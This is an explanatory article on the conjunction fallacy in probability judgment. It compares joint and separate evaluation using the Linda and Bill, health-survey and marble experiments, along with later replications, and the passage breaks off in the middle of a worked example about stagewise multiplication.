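# Joint versus Separate Evaluation of a Compound Event and Its Components

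## Compound events and two ways of asking about them

A compound event, which logicians call a conjunction, happens only if two or more other events, its components, all happen. For example, "It will snow tomorrow and the 7:40 train will run late" has two components, the snow and the late train. People judge how likely compound events are whenever they plan a journey or forecast a war, and psychologists have studied their mistakes for decades. One mistake is to rate a compound event as more probable than one of its components. Even someone who knows nothing about snow or trains can recognise this mistake, because a compound event cannot be more probable than any of its components.

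Suppose a researcher wants to know whether commuters make this mistake. She can ask the same commuter how likely the train is to run late tomorrow and how likely it is that snow falls and the train runs late. Or she can randomly split a group of commuters, ask half only about the late train and the other half only about snow with a late train, and compare the average answers. Only commuters who see both questions can compare them and notice that every snowy morning with a late train is also a morning with a late train. How much seeing both questions helps depends a good deal on how the researcher words them and lays them out.

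### The conjunction rule and the multiplication rule

Picture 100 winter mornings at the station. Snow falls on 20 of them, the train runs late on 30, and on 12 mornings both things happen. Those 12 mornings are among the 30 late ones, so they can't outnumber them, whatever the weather does. With A for snow, B for the late train and P for probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

This is the conjunction rule. The same count shows that P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) either, because the 12 mornings are also among the 20 snowy ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not the components are related. It also holds in several rival theories of belief that depart from standard probability, so someone who breaks it can't use one of those theories as a defense. A researcher can detect a violation without knowing how often the train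 really runs late. This matters a great deal for forecasts of unique events, because nobody knows their true probabilities.

A stricter rule fixes the probability of the compound event exactly. It needs the idea of conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. On the 20 snowy mornings the train ran late 12 times, so the probability of a late train given snow is 12/20, or 0.60, twice the figure for mornings in general. (The order matters: the probability of snow given a late train is 12/30, or 0.40.) The multiplication rule is then:

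P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here that is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which matches the count. Multiplying the two plain probabilities, 0.20 × 0.30, would give 0.06, half the right answer. This is correct only when the events are independent, meaning that snow makes no difference to the train.

Anyone who obeys the multiplication rule also obeys the conjunction rule, because P(B given A) is at most 1, so multiplying P(A) by it can't give more than P(A). The same reasoning applies to P(B). The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a commuter puts snow at 20%, a late train at 30%, a late train given snow at 60%, and snow with a late train at 18%. Her 18% is below both components, so it satisfies the conjunction rule, but it violates the multiplication rule, which gives 20% × 60% = 12%. Tversky and Kahneman note that testing the multiplication rule requires numerical probabilities, while testing the conjunction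 rule requires only a ranking of events. The earlier studies they cite mostly tested the multiplication rule and found that people generally put compound events above the product of the parts, which doesn't necessarily violate the conjunction rule.

A forecast can follow both rules and still be inaccurate. A commuter who gives a 90% chance of snow, a 90% chance of a late train given snow, and an 81% chance of both is consistent, but her forecasts for this line are badly wrong. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, call agreement with the laws of probability coherence and agreement with the facts correspondence. If half the marbles in one box and 80% of those in another are black, the chance of drawing a black marble from each is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. An answer of 0.48 is below the probability of either component but still too high.

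Their experiment measured both kinds of accuracy. Twenty-nine students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of particular single draws and of particular pairs of draws. After one round of sampling, the estimates for pairs were too high by 0.18 on average. After another round gave the students more experience with the components, these estimates were still too high by 0.17, but the students were better at telling the likelier pairs from the less likely ones. About half of the judgments on pairs broke the conjunction rule in each round. The study was small and used an artificial task, but with such a task the experimenter knows the right answer.

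### Joint and separate evaluation

The terms "joint evaluation" and "separate evaluation" come from research on preferences. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish between seeing several options side by side and seeing one in isolation. Applied to probabilities, joint evaluation means that one person judges the compound event and its component in the same sitting, while separate evaluation means that a different group judges each.

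The evaluation mode can matter a lot even when nothing else changes. In one experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, participants decided what salary to offer two computer programmers. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among people who saw only one candidate, the order reversed, with $26,800 for the experienced programmer and $32,700 for the one with better grades. The proposed explanation is that a grade means something by itself, whereas 70 programs is hard to judge without another number for comparison. No participant was wrong, since employers may value whichever qualification they like. Under the conjunction rule, however, a compound event cannot be more probable than its component,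 so a change of mode can lead people into an error or out of one.

The line between the two modes isn't perfectly sharp. Hsee and colleagues note that researchers also use the term "separate evaluation" when the same person judges the options at different times. They count only evaluation by different people as pure, because someone judging the later option may remember the earlier one. A questionnaire with the late train on page one and snow with a late train on page nine is joint evaluation by the definition above, though a weak form of it.

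A person commits the conjunction fallacy by rating a compound event above its component in joint evaluation. A conjunction effect occurs in separate evaluation when the group that judges the compound event gives higher ratings than the group that judges the component.

Published work uses these names much more loosely. Tversky and Kahneman define the fallacy as above and reserve "conjunction errors" for comparisons between groups, but a few pages later they also use the term for people who had judged both events. Nilsson and colleagues use "conjunction error" for a single person's violation. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) uses "conjunction effects" for both designs. A later replication of that work with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, uses "conjunction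 effect" and "conjunction bias" for a comparison between groups. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* includes a result from separate groups under that title. Readers who see any of these terms therefore need to check who judged which events.

The distinction matters because the two modes produce different kinds of number. Suppose 100 commuters answer both questions, and 40 of them give the higher figure to snow with a late train. Then 40% committed the fallacy, and the researcher could identify each of them. Now suppose 50 other commuters judge only the late train and average 25%, while 50 more judge only snow with a late train and average 32%. That is a conjunction effect of 7 percentage points, but nobody has contradicted himself, because each person gave only one answer. The gap might come from nearly everyone in the snow group answering slightly high, or from a few people who said 90%.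 Chance might also have put more of the pessimistic commuters in that group, so the researcher needs a statistical test before interpreting the gap. Comparing a share of people with a gap between averages requires extra assumptions, and any claim that joint evaluation makes the error "rarer" depends on them.

Separate evaluation can't identify a single person in error, but Tversky and Kahneman argue that it may give a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning. A physician or a political analyst usually considers one event, without a broader or narrower version to compare it with. Even an expert would struggle to make sure that no more detailed version of the event would have seemed more likely to her. Mellers and colleagues report the argument that judging both events may itself give people a cue to the correct rule. If so, good performance in joint evaluation shows that people can apply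 the rule with help, but it doesn't show how they judge a single event without that help.

### Judging probability by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman trace many of these errors to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman describes this as answering an easier question in place of a harder one, usually without noticing. His example is an experiment about Tom W., a fictitious graduate student described as tidy, dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. The experimenters had written the description to fit the less popular fields, so the two sets of answers were negatively correlated (−0.65). Psychology graduate students then ranked the fields by how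 likely Tom was to be in them. Their ranking almost matched the resemblance ranking (a correlation of 0.97), although they had learned that the description was based on dubious personality tests. Adding a fitting detail to an event can therefore make it seem more probable, even though the detail can never raise its actual probability. The best-known case is Linda, a fictitious woman whose description fits "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller".

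Resemblance is a reasonable guide to frequency because typical things are often common, and *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) calls such mental shortcuts "usually effective". People can also tell resemblance from frequency when a question asks about only one of them. In two surveys by Tversky and Kahneman, 65% of one group said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, while 83% of another group said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic.

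It probably doesn't explain every error, though. The Basel students also overestimated compound probabilities for marbles, which have no personalities to match. Nilsson and colleagues found that most of them seemed to average the two component probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. With the weight of 0.8 that the researchers assumed, the estimate for two black marbles is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56, which is above both the true probability of 0.40 and the 0.50 for one of the components. But averaging can't explain every error either, since an average never lies outside the numbers that go into it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students about a runner, 48% ranked "a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under four minutes" above both of its components. Tversky and Kahneman accept that averaging may produce some of the errors, particularly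 when people get the component probabilities as numbers.

### Asking step by step

A forecaster can also avoid judging the compound event in one go. Take the chance that a town opens a new footbridge by the end of next year, on a plan with three steps: the council approves the money by March, a contractor starts work by June, and the builders finish by December. In stagewise elicitation the forecaster gives a probability for each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiplies. Suppose she says 80% for the money, 70% for the start given the money, and 50% for finishing given both:

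0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.28

The 28% is the stagewise product. If she had instead estimated the whole plan directly at, say, 45%, that would be her overall judgment. The stagewise product uses the multiplication rule with one more step, so an added detail can only lower the running total or leave it unchanged. Here the total falls from 80% to 56% to 28%. Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a judgment into parts and calculating gives "some protection" against conjunction errors, though intuition would still affect the individual answers.

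Multiplication also compounds any underestimates in those answers. Lowering each of the three steps by 10 percentage points cuts the product from 28% to about 17%. If people's answers to the steps tend to be too low, as critics who speak of a "multiple-stage fallacy" allege, then the method prevents overestimates of a compound event's probability but produces underestimates instead.

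## Linda and Bill in 1983

Tversky and Kahneman's first test of the conjunction rule, reported in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981), used separate evaluation. In Jerusalem in 1974, 184 people read four short personality sketches. Each sketch fitted an occupation, such as cab driver, and clashed with a political party, or the other way round. Half the readers saw the occupation and the party as two separate entries in a list of possibilities. The other half saw them combined in one entry, such as a cab driver who belongs to the Labor party. The other four entries were the same for everyone. Among people who ranked their list by probability, there was a conjunction effect: one group ranked the combined entry higher than the other group ranked the ill-fitting component.

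Tversky and Kahneman next showed both events to the same people. They expected this to make violations much rarer, and thought even a little statistical training would prevent most of them.

### Two sketches and eight statements

Tversky and Kahneman wrote two sketches in English. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a philosophy degree, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Bill is 34, intelligent but unimaginative, compulsive and rather lifeless. At school he did well in mathematics and badly in social studies and the humanities. Eight statements follow each sketch. Five of them are fillers, which are neither the compound event nor one of its components.

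| | Linda | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Component that fits the sketch | active feminist | accountant |
| Component that doesn't fit | bank teller | plays jazz as a hobby |
| Compound event | bank teller and active feminist | accountant who plays jazz as a hobby |
| Filler items | social worker; insurance seller; primary-school teacher; League of Women Voters member; bookstore worker who takes yoga | reporter; architect; surfer; mountain climber; physician who plays poker |

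When 88 undergraduates ranked the statements by resemblance alone, 85% put the compound event between its two components for Linda, and 87% did so for Bill. That order is reasonable for resemblance, but using it to rank probability is a mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman distinguish three kinds of test. An indirect test uses separate evaluation, and the other two use joint evaluation. In a direct-subtle test, one person judges both the compound event and the component, but nothing draws attention to the overlap between them. A direct-transparent test makes the overlap hard to miss by adding inclusion cues, which are features of the question that help people see that the compound event is a subset of the component. The list of eight statements is a direct-subtle test because fillers separate the compound event from the component.

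### The same ranks in both modes

Three groups of students took part in the main study. The naive group were undergraduates with no training in probability or statistics. The informed group were medical students and first-year graduate students in psychology and education, all of whom had taken at least one statistics course. The sophisticated group were doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school who had taken several advanced courses. Each student first ranked all eight statements for one sketch from most to least probable, then ranked a shorter list for the other sketch. The shorter list contained the fillers and either the compound event or its two components.

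The lists differ in length, so the table shows each event's rank relative to the five fillers, from 1 (most probable) to 6. "Component" means the component event that doesn't fit the sketch.

| Students | Sketch | Committed the fallacy (joint) | Joint: compound / component | Separate: compound / component | Number in separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Bill | 92% of 94 | 2.5 / 4.5 | 2.3 / 4.5 | 88 |
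| Naive | Linda | 89% of 88 | 3.3 / 4.4 | 3.3 / 4.4 | 86 |
| Informed | Bill | 86% of 56 | 2.6 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 4.2 | 56 |
| Informed | Linda | 90% of 53 | 3.0 / 4.3 | 2.9 / 3.9 | 55 |
| Sophisticated | Bill | 83% of 32 | 2.6 / 4.7 | 2.5 / 4.6 | 32 |
| Sophisticated | Linda | 85% of 32 | 3.2 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 4.3 | 32 |

Seeing both statements did not help overall, since the gap between compound event and component neither shrank nor reversed in joint evaluation. Naive students ranked the feminist bank teller 1.1 places above the bank teller in both modes. Across the six rows, the gap is wider in joint evaluation twice, wider in separate evaluation twice, and equal twice. Neither naive students nor doctoral students in decision science noticed the repeated attributes and applied the rule, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected even the naive students to do so. These results contradict the simple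 claim that joint evaluation makes the error rare.

The effect depends on the sketch. When people learned only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all ranked "feminist bank teller" below both of its components. They may have done this without thinking of the conjunction rule, because nothing about an unknown 31-year-old woman makes feminism seem especially likely. The effect also requires the added detail to be compatible with the rest of the event. People gave "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" a lower probability than either component, even though being bored by music fits Bill's description well.

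### Physicians and their patients

Because no one has much expertise on a fictitious bank teller, Tversky and Kahneman gave medical problems to 103 internists, 37 of them on a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 with admitting rights at the New England Medical Center. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman has a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gallbladder operation. The physicians ranked six entries by how likely she was to experience them. One entry was partial paralysis, a very unusual symptom of such a clot. Another combined partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom.

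On average, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination above the unusual symptom alone, with a range of 73% to 100% across problems. The mean ranks of the combination and the single symptom were 2.7 and 4.6 in joint evaluation, and 2.8 and 4.3 in separate evaluation. The students had ranked a full list before a shorter one, so the first task might have influenced the second. The physicians did the separate problems first, and the two modes still gave nearly the same ranks.

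### Making the overlap obvious

Tversky and Kahneman call their next experiments "increasingly desperate manipulations". The fillers may have kept people from comparing the two key statements, so they gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia Linda's sketch with only those two statements and asked them to tick the more probable one. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. Reversing the order of the statements made no difference.

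People may also have heard "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Asking someone to choose between a category and a special case of it is odd, so a cooperative listener may look for a more sensible question. Under that reading, the popular answer breaks no rule of probability. For example, if seven out of ten bank tellers who match the sketch are feminists, feminist tellers outnumber the others. Rating each statement separately is a more natural task, even when one event includes the other, so it gives people less reason to reinterpret them. A new group of 119 students rated both on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). The averages were 3.5 for the bank teller and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller, and 82% of the students gave the compound event the higher rating.

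Another 58 students picked the more convincing of two arguments, which tested whether people recognise the rule when someone else states it, even if they don't think of it themselves. One argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers aren't feminists, and Linda could be one of those. The other was based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65% preferred it.

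The next test replaced the plain bank teller statement with one saying that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist, which explicitly includes feminist tellers. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the compound event higher, 16% rated it lower, and 27% gave equal ratings, which the rule also allows. The inclusion cue may explain only part of the drop from 82% to 57%. When separate groups rated one statement each, the averages were 3.3 for the plain bank teller, 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. The first two statements describe the same event, but mentioning feminism seems to have made the second sound more like Linda, and that alone would narrow the gap.

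Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable", which they might take to mean "plausible" or "believable", and gives them a reason to think about when each option pays. When 60 students chose which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller", although the "bank teller" bet would also win if Linda were a bank teller but not a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman also removed the word "and" by using a game of chance. Someone rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and players win $25 if the sequence they have chosen appears in the results. One option was red-green-red-red-red; another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but its mix of colors looks more typical of the die. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence,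 as did 62% of those who only imagined playing. Informal interviews suggested that few had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When 88 other students saw arguments for each option, 76% accepted the correct argument, compared with 35% in the Linda version. The logic is the same in both, so recognising a valid argument evidently depends on the setting.

The last variation tested 64 graduate students in the social sciences, all of whom had taken several statistics courses. On the two-statement rating scale, 36% committed the fallacy, and the average rating was lower for the feminist bank teller (3.5) than for the bank teller (3.8). Statistical training had made no difference with the list of eight statements, and removing the fillers had done little for untrained students, but with both changes only a minority committed the fallacy. Joint evaluation can therefore make the fallacy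 much less common, provided that people can see the overlap and know what it implies. Interviews support this, since untrained students generally noticed the overlap in the transparent versions but didn't think it settled the question. One accepted the rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

Linda was an unusually stubborn case. Small changes of wording worked far better in questions from the same paper about men with heart attacks.

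### Hearing "bank teller" as "not a feminist"

If people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, most of these errors could be reasonable answers to a different question. Tversky and Kahneman answer this objection mainly with the separate groups. People who never saw "feminist bank teller" had no contrasting entry that would push them to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists, yet they still ranked it lower than others ranked the compound event. Their list did include "active in the feminist movement", which some may have treated as an alternative to being a bank teller. The "whether or not" study rules this out, because the people who rated the plain bank teller statement had seen only one other statement, about a social worker. The bank teller still averaged 3.3, against 4.5 for the compound event.

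This shows that something other than misreading contributes to the effect. It doesn't show how many of the 85% in the two-statement test misread the question, because the contrast between the statements can mislead people only when they see both. Estimating that number requires evidence from joint evaluation.

The physicians were told that the patient could have more than one of the conditions. At the end, 62 of them answered a question about how they had understood a symptom in the list. Sixty had taken it to be among the patient's symptoms, and two had taken it to be the only one.

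Similar evidence comes from tennis. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for Bjorn Borg, supposing that he reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. A separate group of 56 students then marked which possible match scores fitted each description. They counted matches that Borg went on to win as cases of losing the first set, so they did not take the shorter description to mean that he lost the match. Although the groups were different, they probably understood such plain sentences the same way.

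Later researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" to the options, so that people would have no reason to read plain "bank teller" that way. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a survey of more than three decades of research, this lowered the error rate, but errors remained common. The survey concludes that the original rates were somewhat inflated, and that a suitable story with careful wording can still produce errors in more than half of judgments. Pagin (2019), in *Exploring the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found even less support for the objection. Among 157 participants, blocking the "not a feminist" reading didn't reliably reduce errors. The rival explanation is that people overlook the overlap between the two sets, but a cue to this overlap did not help as much as that explanation had predicted.

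Collins (2019), in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a different reply from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepts the reading but argues that it doesn't help. He says that most bank tellers, even those who once joined anti-nuclear protests, probably aren't active feminists, so "bank teller and not a feminist" should still rank as more probable than "bank teller and feminist". This may well be true, but it is a guess about something nobody in the debate had measured, whereas the conjunction rule doesn't depend on such facts.

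Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy, rather than a misunderstanding, when most people who gave it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error of thinking and should have known better. Someone who misunderstood the question would blame the wording. One of Tversky and Kahneman's early examples, in which people thought an athletic man more likely to be a gym teacher than a teacher, is doubtful by this standard, because "teacher" can be heard as excluding gym teachers. The evidence is better for Linda and Bill. When they interviewed 36 of the informed students, more than two-thirds said they had put the compound event first, gave resemblance as a reason, and agreed on reflection that they were wrong. Only one claimed to have misinterpreted the question. The interviewers had just presented the argument for the rule, which may have encouraged agreement. But 24 physicians,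 mostly hospital residents, reacted in much the same way when they discussed their own errors, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

### Money and conversation

The students of 1983 mostly worked alone, with nothing to gain from a correct answer. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the two-statement Linda test with 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, leaving out psychology majors, who might have known the problem. Some students received $2 for filling in the sheet. Others learned that there was a correct answer and that choosing it would earn them $4. Students worked alone or talked quietly in pairs or threes, but each made an individual choice. The shares that committed the fallacy were:

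| | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% of 86 | 33.0% of 94 |
| In pairs | 48.2% of 56 | 13.2% of 38 |
| In threes | 25.6% of 39 | 10.4% of 48 |

Even the students who worked alone with no reward for accuracy had a far lower error rate than the 85% of 1983, on the same sketch and the same two statements. The experiment doesn't explain that difference. The error rate was lower with the reward in every row, although the money may not account for the whole drop. Only the students in the right-hand column had been told that the question had a correct answer, which would matter a good deal to anyone who thought the researchers wanted an opinion.

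Conversation helped less than it could have. If a student who saw the answer could always convince the others, a pair would fail only when both members would have failed alone. With an individual failure rate of 58.1%, that would happen in 0.581 × 0.581, or 34%, of pairs, and by the same reasoning in 20% of groups of three. The actual rates without the reward were 48% for pairs and 26% for groups of three, so some students who had the right answer evidently failed to persuade their partners or gave it up.

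*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, also reports sessions with 433 students in which the researchers accidentally left the word "single" out of Linda's sketch. Among students who worked alone without the reward, the error rate was 32%, or 36% after allowing for psychology students who might have known the problem. Leaving out the word made about as much difference as the $4 reward did with the full sketch. The researchers suppose that Linda seemed a less typical feminist without the word "single". In these sessions the reward had no statistically significant effect.

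Payment doesn't always reduce errors in other experiments either. It made no difference in the game with the colored die, and Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found errors as frequent with bets and unambiguous wording as with ordinary questions about probability. Payment may make people try harder, which helps only if they can find the overlap and see why it matters. This would explain the results with both the die and Santa Barbara. The benefit of thinking aloud was similarly limited in adults. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that it reduced errors about people in personality sketches, but not errors about whether one player or a team of two was more likely to draw winning poker chips.

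Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy matters little for economics, since people who face important decisions usually have something at stake and consult others. Their evidence supports this for choices where people see both options. All 361 students saw "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" side by side, with no fillers between them. Consulting friends may help an investor much less if the friends have also heard only one detailed story about a company's future.

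## The health survey

The Linda and Bill problems included personality sketches, but another problem in the same paper did not. Tversky and Kahneman asked undergraduates with no training in statistics about a health survey of adult men in British Columbia, "of all ages and occupations". On average, the students estimated that 18% of the men had had one or more heart attacks, and that 30% were over 55 and had also had one or more heart attacks. Of the 147 students, 65% gave the higher estimate to the compound event.

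No fillers separated the two questions, and every man in the second category is plainly also in the first. Swapping the order of the two components made no significant difference. Statistical training helped, as it had with the two-statement version of the Linda problem. Among 62 advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken at least one statistics course, 28% committed the fallacy.

The 30% average combines two very different kinds of answer, and perhaps hardly any student gave an estimate close to 30%. Students who committed the fallacy put the compound event at 45% on average. For the overall average to be 30%, the remaining third must have averaged about 2%, or at most 5% after allowing for rounding.

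### Two small changes to the questions

Tversky and Kahneman then tried two changes on new groups of untrained students. One was to ask for the percentage of men over 55 before asking about the compound event, so that people had estimated both components by the time they reached it. The other was to describe a survey of 100 men and ask "how many of the 100" fell into each category. A further group got both changes. The shares that committed the fallacy were:

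| | Estimated heart attacks, then the compound event | Also estimated men over 55 before the compound event |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% of 147 | 31% of 159 |
| Counts out of 100 men | 25% of 117 | 11% of 360 |

All four groups judged the compound event and its component together, so error rates under joint evaluation ranged from 11% to 65%. Using counts instead of percentages and adding a question about age both work as inclusion cues, and neither seems to make the other redundant. The age question cut the error rate by about half with percentages and by slightly more than half with counts. Counts alone produced a slightly lower error rate than the age question alone (25% versus 31%), but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance.

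Published accounts of the 11% figure differ. In a 1996 paper on cognitive illusions, Kahneman and Tversky attribute it to reversing the order of the questions. Their technical report *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and the journal article that followed it that year both report that this group also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the compound event. The 1983 description is the better one to follow because it comes from the original report of the experiment and matches the 31% condition.

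Tversky and Kahneman suggest that counts encourage people to imagine individual men, some of whom belong to both categories. Psychologists later debated at length how frequencies affect these judgments. Estimating the size of each category first seems to prompt people to think about the overlap. It may also help prevent a misreading, because someone who has just written down how many men are over 55 is less likely to treat the next question as one about older men only.

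Both cues worked much better than the arguments, bets and "whether or not" wording that Tversky and Kahneman had tried in the Linda problem, though neither reveals the answer. Their explanation is that people recognize more easily that the conjunction rule applies when the events are concrete classes, such as groups of men in a survey, than when they are properties of one person. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in several ways. The Linda experiments used different cues, and Linda's sketch gave people a strong reason to prefer the compound event.

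### Mr. F. and Mr. G.

The survey question included no sketch of a person, so something other than resemblance to a sketch must have made older men with heart attacks seem so numerous. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was the link between age and heart disease. To test this, they asked 115 students about one man, Mr. F., picked at random from the survey. The students judged whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. The compound event was chosen by 58% of them.

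Another 90 students read about two unrelated men, both picked at random. They chose between Mr. F. having had one or more heart attacks, and that together with Mr. G. being over 55. The error rate fell to 29%.

Splitting the attributes between two random men, F. and G., doesn't change the probability of either attribute. If people simply averaged the two probabilities, as most of the Basel students seemed to do with marbles, they should have made the error equally often in both versions. The drop from 58% to 29% therefore suggests that the connection between the events contributed to the error. Averaging could still explain some of the 29% who made the error when the events were unconnected.

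Heart attacks are more common among older men, so people are right to judge the version about one man more probable than the version about two. Their mistake is to judge the combination of older age and a heart attack more probable than a heart attack alone, which no connection between the two can justify. A second possible reason for the drop is that Mr. G.'s age is so obviously irrelevant to whether Mr. F. has had a heart attack that some students may have suspected a trick and read more carefully.

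A plausible motive can have the same effect in separate evaluation. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank four possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". The other group's list included the same finding with a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. The second finding is narrower, since Mr. P. might have killed out of revenge or in self-defense. Yet 50% of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the killing alone.

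### Did people answer a conditional question?

Some students may have misread "What percentage are over 55 and have had a heart attack?" as the similarly worded "What percentage of those over 55 have had a heart attack?" The answer to the second question is a conditional probability. It can correctly be higher than the percentage of all the men who have had a heart attack, because older men are more likely to have had one.

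Tversky and Kahneman put the conditional question to 55 new students, whose average answer was 59%. This was significantly higher than the 45% that the students who committed the fallacy had given for the compound event. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people who commit the fallacy do not simply answer the conditional question instead of the one about the compound event.

That conclusion applies to the group as a whole, and many individuals could still have misread the question. If six in ten of those students had answered the conditional question with 59%, and the rest had said 24%, the average would also have been 45%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest, when discussing forecasts that include a cause, that the conditional probability acts as an anchor, which raises the estimate for the compound event without replacing it. The averages are compatible with both explanations. The individual answers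 might distinguish between them, since misreading should produce a cluster around 59%.

### Direct estimates and the product of the parts

Breaking the conjunction rule is an extreme form of a more common error, estimating the probability of a compound event as higher than the product of its parts' probabilities. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, found this error by having people choose between a gamble that paid if a single event happened and one that depended on a series of events.

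In one pair of bets, people could choose between drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of seven reds is 0.90 to the seventh power, or about 48%, so the single draw is the better bet. Most people preferred the seven draws. This choice doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the single draw comes from a different bag and isn't a component of the series. An estimate of 60% for the series would also obey the rule, since it is below the 90% chance of red on each draw, but it would still be too high.

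People made the opposite mistake when one success in a series was enough. Drawing at least one red in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a probability of about 0.52, yet most people preferred to bet on a single draw with a probability of 0.5. Bar-Hillel hypothesized that estimates for a series stay too close to the probability of one of its events, which would explain both results. Such estimates are too high when every event must happen and too low when one is enough.

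An error count like the health survey's misses estimates that are higher than the product of the component probabilities but lower than each component. The commuter made such an estimate when she gave 18% for snow with a late train, though her own figures multiplied to 12%. Longer chains leave more room for these estimates. For two independent events at 50% each, the product is 25% and the conjunction rule allows anything up to 50%, twice the product. For six such events, the limit is still 50% but the product is about 1.6%, so a forecaster who judges the chain directly can give an estimate some 32 times too high without breaking the rule.

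### Landfills and spinners

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) measured this excess for chains of three events. In one experiment, 115 people considered the risk that chemicals would leak from a hazardous waste landfill, that a person would be exposed to them, and that the exposure would make that person ill. Three spinners, each with a black sector, showed how likely these events were, and people estimated the chance that all three would happen for each of 12 sets of spinners. With a small allowance for misjudging the size of a sector, about half of the people broke the conjunction rule no more than twice.

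| Calculated chance of all three events | Average estimate, all 115 people | Average estimate, the 57 who broke the rule at most twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 1.6% | 14.1% | 3.3% |
| 12.5% | 29.7% | 13.8% |

The people who mostly followed the rule did far better. They were nearly right for the most likely chains, but their average for the least likely chains was still seven times too high. Some of this may come from averaging estimates near zero, since an estimate of a 0.2% chance can be at most 0.2 percentage points too low, but a careless one can be 20 points too high.

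In another task, Fischhoff gave people three blank spinners and asked them to color in black sectors so that all three arrows would land on black 25% of the time. Each sector would have to cover about 63% of its spinner, but the sectors they drew averaged about 38%, which gives a chance of less than 6%. People failed to see how quickly a chain of uncertain events becomes unlikely even when they didn't have to write down small probabilities, so it is hard to attribute the error only to trouble with numbers.

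Describing the events as a sequence didn't improve estimates either. In one version, the spinners formed a lottery in which play stopped as soon as an arrow missed the black. People who read this description were no more accurate overall than people who imagined all three spinners turning at once. People can evidently think of events in order without multiplying their probabilities.

The excess also appears in both joint and separate evaluation. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) had the same people judge the different events in some designs and separate groups judge them in others. Her events were repeated or unique, with or without causal links, and people answered in percentages or in chances. She concluded that people used different strategies in different situations, and that all of these strategies led to overestimates. Tversky and Kahneman add that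 her participants gave higher estimates for compound events when they judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which agrees with their own result for counts.

### What multiplying would have added

The students with the 11% error rate estimated both components before the compound event, much as in a step-by-step questionnaire. But they then judged the compound event directly. They were not asked how common heart attacks were among the men over 55, and their answers were not multiplied. The compound event also had only two components, so the survey doesn't test how small errors build up over five or six steps.

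A low error rate also cannot show whether breaking a judgment into parts pushes estimates too low, as critics of stagewise elicitation allege. A student who put the compound event at 1% passed the test, however unrealistic that estimate was.

Multiplication wouldn't automatically have prevented the fallacy, either. Take the average answers from two of the groups: 18% of all the men had had a heart attack, and 59% of those over 55 had. Suppose one student held both beliefs and also thought that 40% of the men were over 55. Her stagewise product would be:

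0.40 × 0.59 = 0.236

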